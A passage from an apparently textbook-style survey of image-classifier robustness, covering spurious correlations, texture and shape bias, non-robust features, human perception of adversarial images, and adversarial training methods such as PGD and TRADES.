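Relying on grass resembles relying on a non-robust feature, since both patterns predict the label and people would trust neither. But they fail under different conditions. A tiny perturbation can reverse a non-robust feature, even though the feature still predicts the label in new, unaltered photographs of the same kind. Grass is hard to fake that way, but it stops predicting the label when the photographs come from somewhere else.

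### Fragile, spurious or both

Researchers often study spurious correlations with Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In 95% of its training images, the background matches the bird, with water birds over water and land birds over land. A network could tell the birds apart in several ways:

| Pattern | After a tiny perturbation | In a different set of photographs |
|---|---|---|
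| The bird's outline | Still works | Still works |
| The fine grain of its feathers | Fails | Still works if the picture is sharp |
| Water in the background | Still works | Fails |
| Faint noise from a camera that took most of the water-bird pictures | Fails | Fails |

The noise in the last row is both non-robust and spurious. Some real networks have relied on visible spurious patterns. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, cite networks for detecting pneumonia and COVID-19 that used markers specific to one hospital and did poorly at others.

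The table is a simplification, because the formal definition of a non-robust feature applies to what the network computes, not to the object in the scene. A lake is large and obvious, but if a network detects it by the fine pattern of its ripples, an attacker can make the network detect a lake where there is none by adding a tiny perturbation to the image.

### Why networks take shortcuts

A network that looked only at the background would label 95% of the Waterbirds training images correctly. If the test images paired birds and backgrounds at random, it would score 50%. Shortcut learning means learning a pattern that works on the training data but is not the intended one.

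Shortcuts are often easier to learn than the intended pattern. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) explains that a network tends to rely on an easy pattern that predicts the label well enough to lower the loss, a tendency known as simplicity bias. The usual loss makes this worse. Each training image pushes up the true label's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. With two classes, p starts at about 0.5. Once the network has learned to use the background, p might be 0.95 for most images, so their push falls from 0.5 to 0.05, leaving little pressure to learn what the birds look like.

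The network may still learn something about the birds. Moayeri and colleagues cite evidence that networks often learn the intended features even when they rely more on spurious ones, and that brief further training on data without the spurious pattern can reduce this reliance.

### Texture and shape

The best-known test of shortcuts in image networks compares texture with shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which the two disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people and four standard networks sorted the images into 16 categories. (The networks were all CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, which scan a picture with small filters.) The shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue:

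shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture came largely from the data. Texture is also enough to classify much of ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the figure fell to 10.0%.

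Texture is a doubtful example of a spurious correlation, however, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. Texture misleads a network only when an object appears without its usual texture, as in a sketch or a statue.

The test also has problems. Its score ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a network that gave 10 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 88 others would have a shape bias of 83%. In the original images, the texture also fills the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing it from the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines.

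In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured the effect, rather than setting these cues against each other. They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that newer architectures and training methods greatly reduce this reliance. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Both sets of experiments suggest that older networks depend on local detail, but the researchers disagree on whether to call that detail texture.

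Newer models do better on the original test but still fall well short of people. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 models. Vision-language models had an average shape bias of 56%, and a large version of CLIP reached 60%. EVA02-B/14, which ranked highest across nine measures of quality, labelled 88% of ImageNet photographs correctly but had a shape bias of only 34%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard image encoders still rely more on texture than shape, and that guiding their training with language shifts them towards shape. These results are for classifiers and encoders, so we can't infer from them how the latest multimodal assistants would do.

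### Backgrounds

Backgrounds are a clearer case of a spurious correlation. ImageNet-9 sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad groups and replaces the backgrounds. The new background comes from another picture in the same group in one version, and from a random group in the other. Both versions contain pasted backgrounds, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network relies on the link between background and label. For a standard ResNet-50, breaking that link lowered accuracy by 9.7% of its original value. Earlier work summarised in *Corner Cases* (2025) found that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds.

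### Detail that people cannot see

Networks can also classify photographs using detail that people hardly notice. Researchers filtered ImageNet photographs to leave only the highest spatial frequencies, which are patterns that change over very few pixels. The filtered images looked plain grey to people, but a network trained on them correctly labelled 50% of new images filtered the same way. This detail occurs naturally in the photographs.

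Such detail can mislead a network as well as help it. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one, and they call fine patterns that point to the wrong label in an unaltered photograph "natural jammers". Photographs that only the standard model labelled correctly were more than twice as common as those that only the robust model labelled correctly. If non-robust features explain both groups, they help more often than they mislead. Across 17 robust models, the share that only the robust model labelled correctly stayed between 3.1% and 5.3%, while the share that only the standard model labelled correctly ranged from 7.6% to 21.0% and rose with the budget used in adversarial training.

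A spurious correlation such as a misleading background should fool many networks on the same photographs. The jammed photographs mostly differed between architectures. Typically, fewer than 15% of the photographs jammed for at least one of two architectures were jammed for both. The overlap was only 40% to 47% even when nothing but the robust model's budget changed. Many of the jammed photographs may be borderline cases, so the counts don't show how many errors non-robust features cause. The low overlap suggests that most of these errors come from how a particular network responds to an image rather than from a misleading pattern that many networks share.

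### Does fixing one failing fix the other?

If both failings came from relying on the wrong patterns, training against attacks might cure both. Moayeri and colleagues found that it can instead make a network rely more on spurious features. They first analysed a linear model that predicts a number from "core" features, which determine the answer, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. An attacker can increase the size of the model's error by

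ε · ‖θ‖_q

where θ is the list of weights. For an ℓ2 attacker, ‖θ‖_q is the straight-line length of that list, and for an ℓ∞ attacker it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose a bird feature and a background feature carry the same information, on the same scale, in the training data. A linear model that uses only the bird feature has weights of 1 and 0, so an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can shift its output by up to ε. Giving each feature a weight of 0.5 reduces the ℓ2 norm of the weights to 0.71, and the maximum shift to 0.71ε. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks therefore favors using both features. Against an ℓ∞ attack, the maximum shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Splitting the weights doesn't help here, because they still add up to 1. But if the background feature varies three times as much as the bird feature, a model can produce the same outputs with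 a weight of one third on the background alone, which limits the shift to ε/3.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets. On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger background gap than standard models, as did five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. For a ResNet-50 trained with a large ℓ2 budget, breaking the link between object and background lowered accuracy by 18.9% of its original value, about twice the drop for the standard network. On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models lost more accuracy than standard models when bird and background didn't match.

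Part of this may be due to lower accuracy. That ResNet-50 labelled only 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% for the standard one, and less accurate models tend to rely more on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues tested this possibility on two other datasets. On pictures with added noise or blur, which leave the background in place, the robust models' accuracy fell roughly in line with their ordinary accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings and from unusual angles, it fell further than that. This supports their explanation, although the unusual angles could also explain the drop.

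They also showed that a spurious pattern can make a network more robust. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually redder and the other five usually greener. The tint changed one colour channel by a quarter of its range, too much for a small perturbation to undo. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and label were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same link.

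Later tests have given mixed results. Hesse and colleagues compared matched groups of models. In the table, robustness is accuracy under attack as a share of clean accuracy, and object focus is how well a model maintains its accuracy when the background comes from another class.

| Models | Robustness | Object focus | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
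| Standard | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Vision-language | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

Adversarial training made networks rely much more on shape but barely changed how much they relied on backgrounds. The vision-language models relied more on shape than their standard counterparts, but they were easier to attack. Correcting a network's preference for texture therefore doesn't make it robust to adversarial examples.

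Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that ℓ∞ perturbations during training reduced reliance on a spurious feature when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to learn. The perturbations did harm when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn. They tested only linear classifiers on artificial data, partly because nobody has a good way to measure how easy a feature is to learn in real photographs.

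Adversarial training clearly helps on medical images. Mouton and colleagues, who had shown that non-robust features alone can classify tissue samples, also compared standard and robust networks on clean images and on images corrupted by noise, blur, compression and similar effects. They measured accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Images | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Standard, corrupted | Robust, corrupted |
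|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Non-robust features evidently helped on data like the training set and hurt when image quality changed. The robust network did better on corrupted images in four of the five datasets, all but the pneumonia one. However, Mouton and colleagues used images of only 32 by 32 pixels and didn't train the standard networks on corrupted images, though doing so might have narrowed the gap. Blur also destroys fine detail whether it is spurious or medically meaningful. Researchers would need scans from other hospitals to tell which it is, and Mouton and colleagues recommend this as a next step.

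These results make sense if adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine patterns and more on coarse ones. That helps when noise or blur destroys fine detail, and it favours shape over texture. But a background is also a coarse pattern, so a robust network can rely on it as much as before, or more. Fog also changes coarse patterns, and in one experiment adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%.

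### Could the hidden patterns be knowledge?

This section has so far treated people's judgement as the standard, but *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that some patterns people can't see may be real properties of the world. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in feathers that look plain to us. These contrasts are real, and a biologist who ignored them might not understand a mating display.

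Buckner gives protein folding as a scientific example. In its first competition, the AI system AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 proteins. He speculates that such networks use complicated patterns spread along the whole protein, which people may find as hard to grasp as non-robust features. If so, a scientist who rejected every pattern people can't understand would give up some accurate predictions.

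Buckner doesn't count every predictive pattern as knowledge, because a pattern can be an artefact, a by-product of how an instrument or a network processes its input. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, reliably indicates a bright light but isn't an object in the scene. He suggests checking whether quite different methods find the same pattern, and whether changing the pattern changes anything else in the world, which erasing a lens flare from a photograph would not do.

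The evidence on image classifiers gives his optimistic possibility little support. Non-robust features learned from labelled photographs were much less useful to networks trained without labels. That counts against them on the first check, although the training of those networks did little to encourage learning such faint patterns. The comparison with birds is also imperfect, because people miss the extra colours for lack of a receptor, however strong the colours are. Non-robust features are in the same pixel values that people see, but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. Nobody has shown that the patterns AlphaFold uses are fragile in this way.

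The source of the labels also matters. People decide which photographs show a cat, so a pattern they can't see may predict their decision but can't be part of what they mean by "cat". Buckner's argument is stronger for a medical scan whose label comes from a later biopsy. A faint pattern in the scan could be a sign of disease that doctors have missed or noise from one hospital's scanner, and high accuracy on more scans from the same hospital wouldn't show which it is.

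## Do people and robust networks see the same things?

People rarely notice the patterns that an adversarial perturbation adds to an image, but the patterns might still affect their judgements. If a perturbation that makes a network classify an image as a cat also makes people more likely to choose "cat", then people and networks use some of the same patterns. Adversarial training might increase this overlap, because it penalises a network for relying on patterns too faint for people to see.

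### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, since perturbations made this way transfer better. They gave each network an added first layer that blurs the edges of the picture, as the eye does. Then they showed 38 people each altered picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of a random pattern, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". At that speed people make mistakes even on clean pictures, so a weak influence can show up in their error rate. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness levels, which was visible, but a person with time to look would generally still name the right animal.

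Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested each perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength but breaks its match with the picture. The flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two test networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, as were 23 of the 32 who sorted broccoli from cabbage. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for an airplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance.

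Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and give the size of the effect. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones. They also repeated the cat and dog test on 50 other people with no time limit, and the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9% respectively. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from perturbations hiding useful parts of the animal.

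### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

To avoid this problem, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some rounds they were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or noisier version can't explain answers that change with the question.

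With perturbations of 2 levels, people picked the version the attack predicted 52% of the time, and a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations picked it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were random guesses, it would have determined about 4 in every 100 choices for people and 71 for the network. The effect on people grew with the size of the perturbation, and with this many participants it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

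Such a bias shows that human vision responds to some of the same patterns as networks do, and in the same direction. It doesn't show that anyone saw a cat in an omelette, because people had to choose one version even if neither looked like a cat. When they classified single altered pictures, they made few errors, even at 16 levels. Still, the result fits the evidence that perturbations contain patterns that predict the label, since there is no reason to expect a quirk of one network's training to make an omelette look more like a cat to a person.

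### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that AlexNet labelled as objects, such as a golden blob that it called a bagel. Given AlexNet's label and a random alternative, people chose AlexNet's 74% of the time. When the choice was from 48 labels, 88% of people did better than chance.

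Doing better than chance is easy with 48 labels, because matching the machine on two pictures of 48 is enough. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that people agreed with AlexNet on only 10% of the pictures, where guessing gives 2%. On handwritten digits with altered pixels, they agreed on 16%, where guessing gives 11%.

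Agreement also depended on which wrong answers people could choose. The network labelled one pattern containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, since these can also have a glowing curve. Across ten patterns with alternatives like these, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, it was 49.8%. People could evidently see a vague resemblance, but not whatever made the network more than 99% confident in one label.

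People easily distinguish between looking like a bagel and being one, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks don't. They also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture that a network labels as one, so we can learn little from their results about the faintest perturbations.

### Why a robust network's gradient looks like an object

Researchers can display an input gradient as a picture, which looks like noise for a standard network but shows recognisable parts of the object for a robust one. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) credits the finding about robust networks to Tsipras and colleagues.

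A linear classifier shows how adversarial training can cause this. Suppose that pixel value i averages μ_i above mid-grey in one class and μ_i below it in the other. The gradient of the score is simply the list of weights w. If an attacker can change every value by up to ε, the average score in favour of the correct class is

Σ (w_i μ_i − ε|w_i|)

A weight with the same sign as μ_i therefore contributes |w_i| · (|μ_i| − ε). In ordinary training ε is zero, so every pixel that differs between the classes is worth using. With ε at 8 brightness levels, a pixel with a μ of 3 levels makes a negative contribution, while one with a μ of 40 levels is still useful. Adversarial training removes the weights on pixels of the first kind and keeps those on the second, so the remaining weights are on pixels where the classes differ by an amount people can see.

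A deep network's gradient changes from picture to picture, so this argument applies only to the network's linear approximation around each one. The argument also doesn't fully explain why the result looks like part of an animal. *MAGIC* (2022) contrasts the proposal that robust networks learn higher-level features with the proposal that adversarial training keeps the gradient closer to the surface on which natural images lie.

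### Making pictures with a classifier

If following a robust network's gradient adds visible parts of objects, an attack on the network should produce pictures. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this with the procedure behind the robustified dataset, which adjusts one photograph, x₁, until its activations just before the class scores match those of another, x₂:

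minimise ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

Here R stands for that layer's activations. With a standard network, the adjusted photograph still looked like the first one even though its activations nearly matched those of the second, whereas with a robust network it came to look like the second. The robust network gave the same result for objects from classes outside the training data. Matching the activations required a perturbation much larger than any used in training, so adversarial training had an effect well beyond its perturbation limit.

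Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same property to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They started from a random blur with the typical colours of a class and ran targeted PGD towards that class. The same method filled in missing parts of photographs and turned horses into zebras. One robust classifier for horses and zebras caused problems, apparently because it relied on the background instead of the animal.

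On ImageNet, the generated pictures got an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. But the score is high when another network labels the pictures confidently, and Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks. On a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better, their method scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. The pictures are better evidence of what the classifier responds to than of how well it generates images.

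### Reusing robust features

Engineers often adapt a network trained on ImageNet to another task. This is called transfer learning (and is unrelated to the transfer of adversarial examples). They can keep the network's features fixed and train only a new linear classifier on top, or retrain the whole network. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tried both methods on 12 datasets. The table gives the accuracy on four of them.

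| New task | Standard, fixed features | Robust, fixed features | Standard, retrained | Robust, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft types | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Pet breeds | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

The robust networks did at least as well on nearly every task, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. The pattern of gains suggests that they did well because they rely on coarse patterns, which helps when pictures lack fine detail, rather than because they had learned more human-like features. The largest gains came on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose tiny pictures have to be enlarged about sevenfold and so contain no fine detail. Networks trained with large budgets also did best on these two datasets, while on most of the others the best training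 budget was about a tenth as large. When Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures in all 12 datasets to CIFAR-10's size and enlarged them again, the differences between datasets largely disappeared. They leave the full explanation open.

### Small changes that alter what people see

Perturbations made with robust networks affect people far more strongly than the perturbations in the omelette experiment did. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 and showed the resulting images to people for a fifth of a second. The 119 participants chose from nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab".

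The largest ℓ2 budget in the main tests was 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Neither random noise of length 30 nor perturbations of that length made with the standard network stopped people recognising a picture. But when the perturbations came from a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. In targeted attacks, people chose the attacker's category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

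If most people's answers decide the correct label, these perturbations change it within the budget. A robustness test would then count a network as wrong for agreeing with people, as with the invalid images on CIFAR-10. The label doesn't change at a fixed distance, because a perturbation that makes a dog look like a bird can be the same length as one that leaves it looking like a dog.

This doesn't undermine the usual ImageNet tests, which use much smaller perturbations. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 20 brightness levels, while RobustBench allows 4. A perturbation within that limit has an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1, and in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments people didn't choose the target even 10% of the time until the length reached about 9. But the result does mean that researchers can't keep raising the limit and treat every change of label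 as a mistake.

Whether these pictures fool people depends partly on what counts as a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues could call their viewers mistaken because people with more time gave the original label. But if people with plenty of time also see a bird in a picture that was originally of a dog, researchers need a standard other than human judgement to say that it still shows a dog.

### Robust networks compared with monkeys and people

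Robust networks can also predict which changes to a picture will affect a monkey's brain. For *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded activity in macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region that supports object recognition. Overnight, they fitted a network to the recordings and used it to design subtle changes to new pictures that would raise activity at chosen sites. The next day, the changed pictures strongly raised activity at those sites and had much weaker effects on others, though the network overestimated how strong and precise the effects would be. A later paper by Reznik and colleagues cites this result as part of the evidence for adversarially trained networks.

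Broader comparisons with the brain are less favourable. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust ImageNet networks with macaque recordings. Their average correlation with the brain was 0.27, slightly lower than for standard networks. Robust networks trained in similar ways had a correlation of 0.69 with one another. This weak match with the brain is compatible with success at steering a few neurons, which only requires a network to predict the effects of particular changes correctly. The network can still organise pictures in general quite differently from a brain. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examined whether more human-like models are harder to attack, and concluded that different kinds of likeness play different roles.

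The most direct test with people is by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched an image generator for pictures that two robust networks confidently labelled differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures using pairs drawn from four networks, and ten people chose between the two labels for each. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each network's label predicted a person's answer 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around that network.

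Those last figures look worse than they are, because the two networks always gave opposite answers. Every human choice agreed with exactly one of them, so the average had to be 50%. The experiment could have shown that people consistently sided with one network, but it didn't. Reznik and colleagues got better evidence by testing 17 other robust networks on the same pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 didn't agree with people more often, but all of them came from the top of the RobustBench ranking, so they covered only a narrow range of robustness.

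The study included no standard networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training helps. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues describe suggests that it does. When a standard and a robust network labelled digits or CIFAR-10-style pictures differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. Gaziv and colleagues found that a robust network came much closer than a standard one to people's sensitivity to perturbations, though people still needed perturbations about twice as strong for the same effect. This evidence supports the claim that adversarial training makes networks rely more on patterns people can see. But the stronger claim that robust networks categorize pictures as people do is false for the pictures Reznik and colleagues used, and Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks confidently label many images that mean nothing to people.

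Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its answer when a training photograph is altered slightly. It gives no direct guidance about stranger pictures, such as one partway between a lion and a race car. People still mostly agree with one another about such pictures, but there is little reason to expect an adversarially trained network to agree with them.

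## How much does adversarial training help, and what does it cost?

At every training step, adversarial training generates new attacks on the training images and teaches the network to label the attacked images correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls it the most widely studied family of defences. On CIFAR-10, it has raised robust accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 from almost zero to about 75%. However, it takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting networks usually label ordinary images less accurately.

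### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the largest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training. One pass through the data looks like this, where η is the size of each weight update:

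```
for each batch of training images x with labels y:
    δ = PGD(x, y)          # attack the current network
    g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ, holding δ fixed
    θ = θ − η · g
```

Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, but Danskin's theorem shows that the update can still hold δ fixed. For example, if the loss is θδ − δ²/2, the attacker's best choice is δ = θ. The loss is then θ²/2, whose slope with respect to θ is θ. Holding δ fixed in the original expression gives a slope of δ, which also equals θ. The slopes match because a small shift in δ barely affects the loss at the attacker's optimum, leaving only the direct effect of θ.

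The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but a network's loss has kinks and PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that the update still lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, and in their experiments the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the compute used in training by counting forward passes, each of which runs an image through the network once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, because computing the gradient for the weights takes twice as much work as the forward pass. Each PGD step takes about two. With ten PGD steps and a loss that compares clean and attacked outputs, a training step takes 27, nine times as many as an ordinary one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025),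 in *Ignition Phase*, reduced training compute by 8% to 25% by starting with ordinary training, which needs no attacks.

### The first results

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
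| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples classified them more accurately than clean images. One-step perturbations are so predictable that the network can learn to identify the correct label from them, a problem called label leaking. The training did not help against PGD.

Training on PGD examples made the network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by eight percentage points. A narrower network lost more, falling from 92.7% to 79.4% on clean images. The smallest MNIST networks could tell digits apart after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they gave every digit the same label. A robust boundary has to avoid the whole permitted region around each image, so it needs a more complicated shape than a boundary that only has to separate the images themselves.

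On MNIST, the best network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack, with a budget of 0.3. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each set pixels below a certain brightness to zero. Most pixels in these digits are nearly black or nearly white, so this erases much of the perturbation. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. They concluded that robust networks "may be within current reach", which proved too optimistic for photographs.

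### Balancing two goals with TRADES

In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced a loss called TRADES, which separates being right from being consistent:

L(x, y) + β · [ max over δ of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) ]

Here p(x) is the network's list of probabilities for the image, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger β gives the second term more weight.

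In principle, raising β makes a model more robust but less accurate on clean images. In practice, it can reduce clean accuracy with little gain in robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues tried five values of β on a transformer trained for CIFAR-10. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% when β was 3, then fell slightly to 70.7%.

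### One-step training and its sudden collapse

If PGD accounts for most of the computation, an obvious way to reduce it is to use a single step. In 2020 Eric Wong and colleagues showed that FGSM training can work after all if each attack starts from a random point within the allowed perturbation. Their CIFAR-10 network trained in six minutes and reached about 45% accuracy under PGD, and *RobustBench* lists it at 43.2%.

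One-step adversarial training has a weakness called catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well for many passes through the data, and then accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within a short time, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply. The network has learned a loss surface curved in such a way that one large step lands on an input it classifies correctly. Other inputs within the allowed perturbation size still fool it, but one-step training never generates them.

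*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that even its strongest one-step set-up collapsed in half of the runs. With an added guard, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and the small ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Under a second strong attack it scored 50.44%, compared with 50.51% for multi-step training. Four runs are too few to rule out collapse, but for a network of this size, one-step training is almost as robust as multi-step training when it doesn't collapse.

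### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower version of the problem. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Ordinary training is much less prone to this decline, and developers often continue it long after the network fits its training data. Stopping adversarial training at the peak matched the gains of nearly all the newer training methods of the time. *RobustBench* lists robust accuracy of 53.4% for their network and 53.1% for the original TRADES network, although the TRADES network was half as wide.

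### Why robustness needs more data

Robust overfitting suggests that 50,000 training images are too few, and Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. A simplified version of their setting, in which each input has 3,072 values, shows why. In one class, every value averages +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 makes any single value a poor guide to the class.

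A learner who sees one labelled example can use that example as the weights of a linear classifier. The classifier labels about 98% of new inputs correctly, because the noise largely cancels out over thousands of values. But the weights are mostly noise, and an attacker who can shift each value by 0.5 can exploit every weight, which reduces accuracy to about 1%. If the learner averages ten examples instead, much of the noise in the weights disappears, and accuracy under the same attack rises to about 93%.

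Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this need. Let the inputs have d values, with noise that grows in proportion to d^(1/4). One example is then enough for high clean accuracy however large d is, but doing much better than guessing under attack takes at least on the order of

ε²√d / ln d

examples. The proof depends on the data, though. For a second artificial dataset, made of values that are all +1 or −1, a classifier that first applies a threshold to each value needs only one example for robustness too. That resembles what the robust MNIST network learned to do. Photographs offer no such easy way out.

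Extra data also helps in practice, as the theory suggests. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10, used an ordinary network to guess the labels, and reached 59.5% accuracy under attack. A year later, a much larger network reached 57.1% without extra data and 65.9% with it, according to *RobustBench*.

Researchers now generate most of their extra training images with diffusion models. Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images while keeping the length of training the same. When they trained a transformer on only real CIFAR-10 images, it was 77.2% accurate on clean images and 56.9% accurate under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the images were generated, accuracy rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone gave nearly the same accuracy under attack, 73.6%. Generated images may have helped partly by reducing robust overfitting,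 because Wu and colleagues always tested the final network instead of stopping training when robust accuracy peaked.

Generated images help even though the diffusion model learned from CIFAR-10. The real images determine what the classes look like, but the model can produce endless variations on them. Memorising the training set is much harder for a classifier that never trains on the same image twice.

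### From 46% to 75%

The table lists the best-known advances on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The 2017 figure is for 20-step PGD, and the later ones are for AutoAttack, the stronger standard test.

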